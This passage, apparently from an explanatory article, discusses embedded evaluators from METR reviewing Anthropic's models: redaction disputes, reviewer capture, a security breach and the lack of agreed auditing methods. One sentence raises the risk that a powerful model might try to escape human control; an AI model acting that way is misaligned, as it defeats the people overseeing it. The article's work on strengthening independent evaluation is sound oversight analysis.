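Fixed categories should make it harder to remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. How much harder depends on how the categories are worded and on who settles disputes (the last row of the table). If one category is "information about training", Anthropic could use it to remove much of what METR learned, and METR would have nobody to appeal to. An intelligence agency had the final say on such disputes at the Huawei centre in Britain, and an arbitrator could do the same here.

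When reviewers use Anthropic's equipment, the company may be able to see what they look at, but leaks are less likely. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners. The six reviewers will share an office with Anthropic's staff for months, and will face the same pull towards the host's point of view as the examiners did. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can send its reviewers away.

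Reviewers also face a problem that better contract terms would not solve. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods also make evaluators' results hard to compare.

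The lack of an agreed method among experts affects independence as well as accuracy. When an accountant approves false figures, another accountant can usually show where the first went wrong. Without an agreed method, a lenient verdict from a captured reviewer looks the same as an honest difference of opinion. Until the methods improve, the public can learn more from the evidence behind a verdict than from the verdict itself, so the heavy redactions in November did more damage than they would have in an ordinary audit.

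Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. METR already has funding and would gain more from a public body that could settle disputes over redactions and ensure that METR's staff could keep working inside a company that strongly objected to their report.
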